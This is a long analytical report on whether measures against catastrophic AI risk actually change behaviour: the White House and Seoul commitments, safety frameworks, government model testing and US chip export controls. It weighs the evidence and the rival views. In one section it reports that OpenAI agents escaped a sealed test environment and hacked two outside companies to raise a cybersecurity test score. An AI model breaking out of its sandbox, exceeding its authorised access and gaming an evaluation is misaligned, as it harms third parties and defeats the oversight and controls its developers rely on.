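# Do measures against catastrophic AI risk change what developers and governments do?

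## The measures and what would count as an effect

Frontier-risk governance means measures by companies or governments against severe, large-scale harm from frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. These harms include help with weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of human control over an AI system. Present-harm regulation means law and enforcement aimed at harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, privacy violations and sexual deepfakes. Governments and frontier developers, the companies that build frontier models, adopted most of their measures against severe risks from 2022 onward, and many of those measures are voluntary. People disagree about whether the measures have changed what anyone does, partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because "it works" can mean anything from someone signing a pledge to the world becoming safer.

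### Four kinds of measure

Voluntary commitments are public promises by companies to a government that carry no legal penalty of their own. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first prominent set at the White House on 21 July 2023. According to the official fact sheet, available as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised to test systems before release with some help from independent experts, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and help outsiders report flaws. Other promises went beyond catastrophic risk and covered watermarks, public reporting, research on bias and privacy, and AI for problems such as cancer and climate change. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang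 and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. It also notes that the first seven companies' promises applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, while the next eight companies' promises applied to models more powerful than their own best one.

Sixteen organisations accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which concentrate on severe risks, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories included Zhipu.ai from China, Mistral AI from France and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, as well as the large American developers. Under the wording in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each organisation committed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025, and to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. Each also agreed not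 to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Signatories could change their approach if they explained the change publicly.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve. The main element is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company promises to strengthen safeguards or halt. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with only a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards can include filters on the model's answers, limits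 on who may use it, and tighter security for the weights. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in eight and conditions for halting development in seven. Companies can rewrite their frameworks, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, five of them since February 2026.

Testing agreements give a government body access to a company's models, often before release. In Britain, that body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute and signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, from NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, describes access to major new models before and after release, and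 feedback on possible safety improvements. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 it had a third name, though most of its record is still under the name CAISI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers frequently supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could examine the models' underlying capabilities. The stated aim is "voluntary product improvements", so developers decide what to change. An executive order of June 2026 added a classified scheme for cyber capabilities. Participating developers are to give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before trusted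 partners first receive it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

Export controls require a government licence to send goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. In October 2022 the United States imposed them on sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it later widened the list. Unlike the promises and agreements above, these rules have legal force. They apply directly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment, and affect those who build models only indirectly.

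### Do the chip controls belong here?

The Commerce Department justified the first rules by citing China's military uses of advanced chips, including for weapons of mass destruction, and human rights abuses. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the stated purpose as preventing China from developing a chip industry that can compete at the most advanced level, which supports AI. Both rationales concern national security and strategic competition rather than the risk that a model escapes control or helps an amateur make a pathogen, and the rules don't restrict what American developers can build. On that view, the controls are trade and defence policy that involves AI only incidentally.

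Supporters of counting chip export controls as a measure against catastrophic AI risk point to what the controls do, whatever the motive for adopting them. Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, is a physical input that a government can license and, to some extent, track. A government that restricts chip sales restricts who can train a frontier model and how soon. Supporters add that a longer American lead would give the leading developers time to be careful. Sceptics reply that the leaders may use the time to go faster, that a rival under embargo has less reason to cooperate on safety, and that the rival will build a chip industry beyond the reach of later controls.

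Much of the early record of frontier-risk governance consists of promises unless we count the chip export controls, which are binding and have large commercial effects. It is sensible to include them as a borderline case, provided that slower AI progress in China is not automatically counted as a reduction in catastrophic risk. That inference needs a separate argument, and supporters and critics of the controls disagree about it in ways that sales figures cannot resolve.

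### From signature to lower risk

A measure achieves its purpose in four steps. Adoption means that a company signs a commitment or publishes a policy, or that a government issues a rule. Compliance means that the company or government does what the measure requires. Changed conduct means that it does something different because of the measure, which is harder to establish than adoption or compliance. Reduced risk means that the different conduct makes severe harm less likely or less bad.

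The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework was widely adopted, but not every signatory kept it. Sixteen organisations signed at once and four more followed. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled after the deadline, lists six signatories with no published framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Anthropic complied fully on this point, but it had published its framework eight months before the summit, so Seoul had no effect on its decision to publish. If a company did write its first framework because of Seoul, the promise would have changed its behaviour, but risk would fall only if the framework then led to tests or safeguards that made a difference.

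A later link can hold even if an earlier one fails. A company might miss the deadline and still hire a security team because of what it signed, so its conduct would change without full compliance. A competitor that never signed might copy the practice.

### The problem of the counterfactual

A measure's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody observes the second of these, the counterfactual. This is a particular problem for voluntary commitments, because a government that wants signatures does best to ask for things companies already do or plan to do. Wang and colleagues found that earlier signatories of the White House commitments scored higher than later ones, and they hypothesize that the earlier group's business practices already fitted the text better. They also found that all sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities,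 which they say market forces give companies a clear incentive to do. Such reporting fulfils a commitment, but the companies would probably have done it anyway.

Other pressures affect the same conduct. Business customers ask about security, and lawyers worry about liability. Competition can push a developer to release sooner, or to match a rival's safety testing. A company whose latest model is suddenly good at breaking into computers has reason to restrict access regardless of what it promised in 2023. These pressures can also hide an effect. If competition would have led a developer to halve its testing, but a commitment prevented the cut, the commitment had an effect even though the amount of testing did not change.

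Suppose researchers try to avoid this problem by scoring the safety practices of two groups of companies from 0 to 100, once before a commitment and again one year after it.

| Invented figures | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Non-signatories | 35 | 50 | +15 |

Companies that signed the commitment improved by 20 points over the year, and companies that signed nothing improved by 15, so something other than signing was raising scores. The estimated effect of signing is the difference between the two changes, 20 − 15 = 5 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

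The estimate assumes that without the commitment, the signatories would have improved by the same 15 points as the others and ended at 55. It could be too high or too low. If the signatories were richer companies already on course to gain 20 points, the true effect is zero. If 6 of the non-signatories' 15 points came from copying what signatories did, the background trend was only 9 points and the effect on signatories was 11. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved in parallel in earlier years, but frontier AI has few earlier years to check, and most of the leading developers signed, which leaves hardly anyone to compare them with. The scoring by Wang and colleagues can describe compliance, but it lacks the scores from before the commitment and the scores for non-signatories that this estimate requires.

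### What the evidence can and cannot show

Scoring public documents is the most systematic way to study compliance. Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to each of the sixteen companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two scorers worked independently and agreed on about 76 percent of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest. A zero means that the scorers found too little public evidence, so the company may still have complied in private. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and companies have a good reason not to describe their weight security in full, because doing so would help an attacker. The scores can also overstate compliance, because companies that make no audio or image models passed the watermarking indicators by default.

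Before-and-after cases follow a particular decision, such as a delayed release or a rewritten policy, and can show exactly what changed and when. Timing alone is weak evidence of cause, and the claimed timing is sometimes wrong. CSIS says that China's output of integrated circuits fell 9.8 percent in 2022 following the export controls, but the controls began in October, so about three quarters of that year's output came before them. A case is much more persuasive when the change follows quickly, matches something specific in the measure and costs the company money, because a company is unlikely to make such an expensive change by coincidence.

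Insiders can explain why they acted, and sometimes what would have happened without a measure. American makers of chip equipment told CSIS that their sales in China would have grown much faster if Chinese chipmakers had not been designing out American tools. Few documents contain such a statement, and this one comes from companies with a commercial interest in the policy. Similar doubts apply when a developer credits its own principles or an official credits their own programme. For government testing, there is often little evidence besides insiders' accounts. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The report's account of the centre's new reporting line to the White House relies on two anonymous former officials. The administration finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but,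 according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), did not release it.

Firm-level econometrics comes closest to the invented example. Researchers take several years of data on many companies, such as sales, investment or patents, and compare the companies a rule affects with similar ones it doesn't. This gives an estimate with a margin of error. The method suits the chip controls, which affect many suppliers and customers, but not safety frameworks, because there are only about a dozen of them and company accounts don't show how well a developer guards its model weights.

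### Why the absence of catastrophe proves little

Counting catastrophes is a poor way to judge whether the measures work. No frontier model has yet caused one on the scale they are meant to prevent, and we would expect none so far whether or not they work. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent without the measures and 0.5 percent with them. Halving the risk would be a great success, but it would raise the chance of four years without a catastrophe only from about 96 percent to 98 percent, so four such years would be very weak evidence that the measures work. A single catastrophe would not show that they were useless, either. The underlying risk also changes as models become more capable, so comparing early and late years would be misleading even if there were catastrophes to count.

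Researchers therefore look at intermediate outcomes. For developers, these include whether they test a model before release, delay or restrict it after a bad result, fix the flaws that testers find, and make safeguards harder to break or weights harder to steal. For the chip controls, researchers usually look at the compute available to Chinese developers and the gap between Chinese and American models. For governments, they look at laws, staff and funding. ABC News reports that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Linking any of these outcomes to the risk of catastrophe requires a further argument. For example, a month's delay lowers risk if the developer uses the month to repair something, and strong safeguards at one company protect the public less if a rival releases an equally capable model without them.

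## The main views and where they part

All sides agree on many of the facts. Companies signed promises, published frameworks and let outsiders test their models, and the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Some people conclude that the measures work, imperfectly. Others conclude that companies weaken or drop voluntary measures once they become a burden, and that only binding rules with outside checks will work. A third group thinks that some measures backfire, especially the chip controls, and a fourth would rather focus on harms that AI already causes.

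Many people hold more than one of these views. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defends voluntary safety practices, asks for binding law and supports export controls. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, thinks controls on chips have failed but wants to keep controls on chipmaking machines. Asking what someone believes about a particular measure is therefore more useful than asking which camp they belong to.

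### The measures work, imperfectly

Defenders of the measures start their case with what has changed since 2023. Before that year, no developer had published a safety framework and no government institute tested frontier models. By 2026, at least twelve developers had frameworks, and CAISI alone had completed more than 40 evaluations.

METR, then called ARC Evals, made the original case for frameworks in *ARC Evals responsible scaling policies*. It called them responsible scaling policies, the name Anthropic still uses for its own framework. The group wanted them to prevent dangerous situations without delaying safe development.

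Paul Christiano, who helped refine the idea, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that even preliminary policies like Anthropic's meaningfully reduce risk. A policy makes protective measures more urgent, and it makes a pause more likely if the company can't get those measures ready in time. It can do both even if the company doesn't comply perfectly. For example, a head of security can make a stronger case for money and staff by pointing to a published threshold that a model is about to cross than by saying only that theft of the weights would be bad. Christiano did not think that voluntary policies could replace regulation.

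In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also argues that companies can influence each other through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Other developers can adopt safety techniques that one company publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, so rivals copy them to compete for staff, and published analyses of risk help outsiders oversee the industry. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, voluntary measures have some of their effect at companies that never signed up to them. But the evidence is one chief executive's recollection, and he names neither the practices nor the rivals. He also accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom.

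Defenders of outside testing make the narrower claim that it reduces the risk that developers who test their own models will see what they hope to see. OpenAI says that third-party assessors protect against this "self-confirmation" and help inform deployment decisions. OpenAI was writing about private assessors, but the same reasoning applies to government institutes. Testers can influence a decision without having a veto, but only if they find something the company's own staff missed and the company cares about it.

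Another defence of the early promises is that they can serve as drafts of later law, even if companies only partly keep them. *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published by Transformer a year after the commitments, reports that several people thought voluntary measures had been a good first step. They said the measures were quicker and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of policies in action. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The office of Senator Wiener, who sponsored the bill, said that it turned companies' voluntary commitments into law.

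SB 53 leaves the content of a framework to the company, and some of its supporters count that as a strength. The best known is Dean Ball, whom Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes as a former White House AI adviser and a prominent critic of SB 1047, the stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. Ball argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and that technologists should lead, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The pace of change supports his argument. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A legislator who had fixed the list of dangerous capabilities at the start of that period would probably have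 chosen badly.

On this view, disclosure comes first because governments need evidence before they can write more specific rules. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) calls SB 53 a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for leaving room to experiment while giving the state timely data on emerging risks.

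The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, defends the chip controls in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025). FDD says the aim was to slow, shrink and degrade China's progress at the frontier, so it doesn't count good Chinese models as a failure. It doesn't count smuggling as a failure either, because training a large model requires large numbers of consistent chips for weeks at a time, and smugglers deliver small, irregular batches at high markups and without warranties. Lenders and business partners also stay away because of the legal risk. A Chinese developer that turns to weaker domestic chips needs more of them, more electricity and bigger data centres to get the same result. FDD also treats the black market as proof that the controls work. High markups are evidence that chips are scarce, but they don't measure how much compute gets through.

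### Promises give way when they cost something

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard their safety frameworks once these became inconvenient. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks when AI companies change or violate their safety policies, describes their reasoning. A frontier training run costs billions of dollars, and the investors and compute providers who pay for it will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. Even if nobody acts in bad faith, a company that began with a real concern for safety must therefore behave like a profit maximiser or lose the resources it needs to stay at the frontier.

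Gallagher thinks events have confirmed the prediction, and describes cases in which OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic evaded, ignored or rewrote their own rules. In the most prominent case, Anthropic removed its core promise to pause in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". His explanation is close to what Hermle and Leicht predicted, and it comes from inside the company with the strongest reputation for safety. But a company that has just weakened a promise has an interest in explaining it this way. The cases were also collected by a watchdog, which looks for failures, so they don't show how often a framework held.

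Economists call this kind of problem a prisoner's dilemma, and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) applies the term to the developers. Suppose two developers each choose to be careful or fast, and the first developer's payoffs are as follows.

| Invented payoffs to the first developer | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| First developer is careful | 3 | 0 |
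| First developer is fast | 4 | 1 |

Each developer scores one point more by going fast than by being careful, whatever the other does. Both therefore go fast and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. A promise to be careful doesn't change these scores, but a fine of 2 points for going fast does. With the fine, a developer that goes fast scores 2 against a careful rival and −1 against a fast one, while a careful developer scores 3 and 0, so being careful is better in both cases.

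The fine works only if someone discovers the violation. If inspectors catch a quarter of violations, the expected fine is 0.5 points, a developer that goes fast gets 3.5 or 0.5 points, and both developers go fast again. With a fine of this size, inspectors would have to catch more than half of violations to prevent this. People who hold this view therefore ask for outside checks as well as binding rules.

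Amodei's Race to the Top can be read as a claim about the same table. If the more careful developer takes recruits and customers worth more than 1 point from its rival, it benefits from being careful even without a law. Hermle and Leicht's prediction implies that this reward is too small once enough money is at stake. They disagree about the size of the reward, which nobody has measured and which may well differ between a cheap practice, such as publishing a test result, and an expensive one, such as holding back a finished model.

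Steven Adler, who formerly led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI (Lawfare, *Steven Adler*), argues that companies should not assess their own work. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) makes the same point about security failures at OpenAI and Anthropic that came to light in July 2026. The public learned of them only because the companies chose to disclose them, and no independent institution would otherwise have discovered or confirmed them. Someone who thinks the measures work could take the same disclosures as a sign that norms of openness have some influence on companies. Both readings fit the disclosed incidents, and outsiders cannot count any that companies did not disclose.

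These critics want verification as well as legal force. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, accepts that SB 53 holds companies to their own commitments, but objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. In the table's terms, the law carries a fine but perhaps a low chance of detection. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer in 2024 that "external assessments with teeth" would eventually be necessary.

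Gallagher argues that audits are not enough either, because if a company writes an undemanding framework, an honest auditor will find that the company followed it. Gallagher agrees with Ball that policymakers should not write the technical standards, but wants someone other than the companies to do it. One model is American accounting, where a nonprofit board of experts writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which government defines the outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways to achieve them. No such institution exists yet for AI.

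### What developers and their employees asked for in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had broken out of a sealed test environment and onto the internet, where they hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents did this to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. He later said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare for new capabilities.

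A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, if one ever became necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown now. OpenAI endorsed the idea in similarly conditional terms, saying that AI might at some point accelerate the development of new models so much that the world would need to pace it (reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

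The White House answered with another voluntary commitment. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei and David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, understood the accord quite differently. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

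Anthropic showed members of Congress a confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) also reports this threshold. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

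In November Amodei set out principles for a broader law. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies. He also wants speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever stronger successors, and a way to govern the pace of frontier development. He still considers a halt or pause neither feasible nor desirable. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

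OpenAI's leaders put more weight on agreement between companies. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared metric. A week later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, asked developers to agree on limits to how capable a superintelligent system could become and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

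The consequences for a company that ignored these proposals differ greatly. Under the accord, it would risk embarrassment. An agreement between developers, unless it carries a penalty, works only while each expects the others to keep it. Amodei's proposed law could force the company to stop. The proposals all acknowledge that one company acting alone cannot do enough, which supports the critics of voluntary measures. They are much weaker evidence that the companies would accept expensive limits, because calling for regulation commits a company to little until a legislature acts. Anthropic's draft sets a high bar for government intervention. Supporters might see that as a guard against arbitrary orders, while critics can reasonably object that a regulated company is choosing the limits on its regulator's power.

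### Some measures backfire

Critics made this argument about safety frameworks almost as soon as the first ones appeared. *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* argues that the frameworks lack core parts of ordinary risk management, give an overly optimistic picture and let companies promise more than they deliver. Its author expected their effect to be negative by default. Someone who wrongly believes a danger is under control has less reason to do anything else about it.

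Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, described a different problem. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the framework created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had found that a model crossed certain thresholds, it would have had to slow down ruinously while competitors kept building. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. But the incentive is bad, and a stricter promise makes it worse, because the people who run the tests know how much a positive result would harm the company. A binding law with the same thresholds would create the same pressure if the developer still ran the tests.

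The best-known claim that a measure has backfired concerns the chip controls, though the think tanks that make it disagree about how far it goes. CSIS found that the controls spurred China's drive to replace foreign chip technology. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) cites a broader historical point from James Lewis of CSIS, that well-intentioned but poorly conceived export controls have often backfired and made it harder to keep a technological lead. His criticism is of badly designed controls, so it does not rule out good ones.

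ITIF is much harsher, and its *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* calls the chip policy largely a failure from the start. Daniel Castro, who leads ITIF, explains why in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026). Chinese companies can't plan billion-dollar businesses around chips that the next rule change may take away, so they buy from Huawei. Their orders pay for Huawei's research and new factories. Programmers then write software for Chinese chips instead of for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and American suppliers lose revenue that would have funded their next generation of products. Reversing the policy may not undo this. When Washington eased restrictions, Chinese agencies and industry associations often opposed a return to American suppliers.

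ITIF still supports keeping advanced AI out of the Chinese military. It wants the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to keep restricting the most advanced chipmaking machines, because it thinks the machines are easier to control than the chips they make. This is somewhat inconsistent with the rest of its case, since controls on machines also push China towards self-sufficiency. American toolmakers told CSIS that Chinese chipmakers were designing their products out. ITIF answers that China may innovate around some of these barriers over time, but that the machines are a significant chokepoint for now.

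FDD replies that Beijing began pursuing self-sufficiency well before the controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and included semiconductors in its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015. This disproves the claim that the controls created the policy, but not Castro's claim that they accelerated it, since a government can want domestic chips for years while its companies keep buying better foreign ones. FDD also argues that China would use any relaxation of the controls to stockpile chips, copy them and reach self-sufficiency sooner.

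Castro agrees with FDD that the controls imposed costs, delayed projects and forced Chinese companies to use less capable technology. But he judges them by whether they preserve America's lead in the long run, whereas FDD judges them by whether they slow China down now. Both could be right. Suppose, with invented figures, that without controls China would match the best American chips in 2040, and that the controls halve its developers' compute but bring that date forward to 2034. The controls would then be restricting China if the most dangerous models arrive in 2030, but would have made it a stronger competitor if those models arrive in 2036.

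Brookings argued that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks, were close and required chips that only the United States had. In February 2026 Brookings thought that AI progress had plateaued, so it favoured the Trump administration's decision to license sales of some advanced chips. That premise did not last. By July OpenAI's agents were breaking into other companies' systems on their own initiative, and in November Amodei described AI surpassing human abilities in one domain after another. By Brookings' logic, rapid progress strengthens the case for tight controls only if the United States alone has the necessary chips. But Brookings notes that Zhipu, a Chinese developer, built its GLM-5 model entirely on domestic chips, with coding abilities similar to those of American systems.

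### The effort belongs on documented harms

Some AI ethics researchers object that measures against catastrophic risk target the wrong harms. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote an influential 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, made this argument in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* (2023), their response to an open letter that asked developers to stop training the most powerful models for six months. They argued that the letter focused on hypothetical future minds and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission, flooding the public with synthetic media and concentrating power. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what their products do.

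Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, criticised the same letter in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023). For each speculative danger in the letter, they named a related problem that already existed. For example, they responded to the signatories' worry about losing control of civilisation by pointing to security flaws that let attackers extract personal data from AI products.

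The practical argument for this view is that officials can find out when a rule against an existing harm fails, and correct it. If hiring software rejects a woman because of her race, she can complain, a court can examine the software, and a regulator can check a year later whether the company changed it. Officials writing rules against a catastrophe that has not happened get no comparable feedback, and they depend heavily on developers for information about the danger.

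Measures against catastrophic risk could also weaken other legal protections, a concern that became more concrete in 2026. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a 269-page bipartisan bill that appeared in Congress on 4 June. The bill would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, and would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours. Anthropic's draft bill would also override some state laws. If Congress suspends state rules that protect consumers and workers in exchange for frontier audits, those groups lose legal protection as well as attention. This trade-off comes from how these bills are written, and a legislature could pass the audits without the freeze.

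One reply is that strong evidence of a harm does not guarantee an effective remedy. We may know that some hiring software discriminates and still pass a law that employers ignore, or one that leads to audits without changing who gets hired. Regulation of present harms has to go through the same steps as a safety framework to get from adoption to reduced harm. Its advantage is that researchers can check each step, and sometimes they will find that it failed. Another reply is that waiting for documentation is a poor policy for irreversible harms. Some harms have also stopped being hypothetical. Loss of control over an AI system was hypothetical when Gebru and her colleagues wrote in 2023, but by July 2026 it had harmed at least two companies.

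### The questions in dispute

Much of this disagreement comes down to six questions of fact.

1. Do developers keep their promises to governments? The answer depends partly on how strictly we read the promises. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the White House commitments, but often weakly.
2. Do safety frameworks bind when they are costly? Only cases in which obeying the framework would have lost a company money or time can answer this. If companies sometimes gave up something valuable, Hermle and Leicht's prediction was too strong.
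3. Does government testing alter what developers release? Institutes can find serious flaws and still have no effect if the developer had already found them or launches anyway.
4. Does legal compulsion add force? Ball expects a law that mainly requires disclosure to do useful work, and ARI expects companies to get around one that nobody verifies. A change in what companies do after such a law takes effect, beyond what they publish, would favour Ball.
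5. Do chip controls slow a rival down or speed it up? They may do both at different times, so a study of Chinese compute over two years could support FDD without refuting Castro.
6. Has present-harm regulation done better? If laws against discrimination or deepfakes have often changed what companies do, the case for moving effort towards them is strong. If they too have mostly produced paperwork, the trouble may lie in how governments regulate AI companies generally.

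## Do developers keep their promises to governments?

Wang and colleagues estimate that by the end of 2024, the companies that signed the White House commitments had publicly documented a little over half of what they had promised. Their study was the first comprehensive check of all sixteen signatories. The estimate is rough because the companies and the White House never agreed on how to tell whether a promise had been kept.

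### How the sixteen companies scored

The three-page commitments contain phrases, such as "protecting children", that can be interpreted in many ways. Wang and colleagues based their 30 indicators on the text's own wording, with two to seven per commitment, and wrote a test for each one. One of the four indicators for the promise on societal risks, for example, was whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with abuse of its products. Only Google and Inflection passed that test, which required a company to identify such a team publicly and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act.

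The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83 percent. Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77 and Microsoft 73. Apple came last with four indicators, or 13 percent. The average in the published results is 53 percent, although Wang and colleagues give 52 in the abstract on the journal's website. Average scores varied even more across the eight commitments than across companies.

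| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and other ways to trace AI-made content | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find dangers) | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

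For model weight security, the abstract reports an average score of 17 percent, with eleven companies at zero, but the detailed scores average 23 percent, with ten at zero. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which the text lists among the zeros and the table gives full marks. On either count, most signatories had published nothing that met any of the three security indicators.

Some of the passes required very little. For example, all sixteen companies met the indicator for joining a forum on safety practices because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, under their August 2024 testing agreements. They were also the only companies whose red-teaming covered every kind of risk named in the commitment. Nine companies had not documented any internal red-teaming.

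### What could move the estimate

The scoring counts undisclosed actions as failures, so true compliance may be higher than 53 percent, especially on weight security. Without the three security indicators, the average rises to about 57 percent. Secrecy is a much weaker explanation for the low score on rewards for reporting flaws, where eight companies scored zero, because a reward attracts reports only if outsiders know about it.

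Other choices made the scores too generous. The eight companies with no audio or image models passed the watermarking indicators by default, and without those indicators the average falls to about 47 percent. Wang and colleagues also gave credit to companies that did the minimum they thought defensible, even if a company's other actions contradicted it. For example, Meta received credit for protecting children because it partners with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

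A yes-or-no score also doesn't measure how well a company did something. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, but Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through internal testing of its GPT-4o model in a week. OpenAI also got full marks for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, although Transformer had found in mid-2024 that its programme excluded problems with the models themselves. OpenAI may have widened the programme before the end of the year, or the scorers may have accepted it with that gap. Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's programmes excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Stein-Perlman told Transformer that the commitment's wording was so vague that a programme with such gaps arguably complied.

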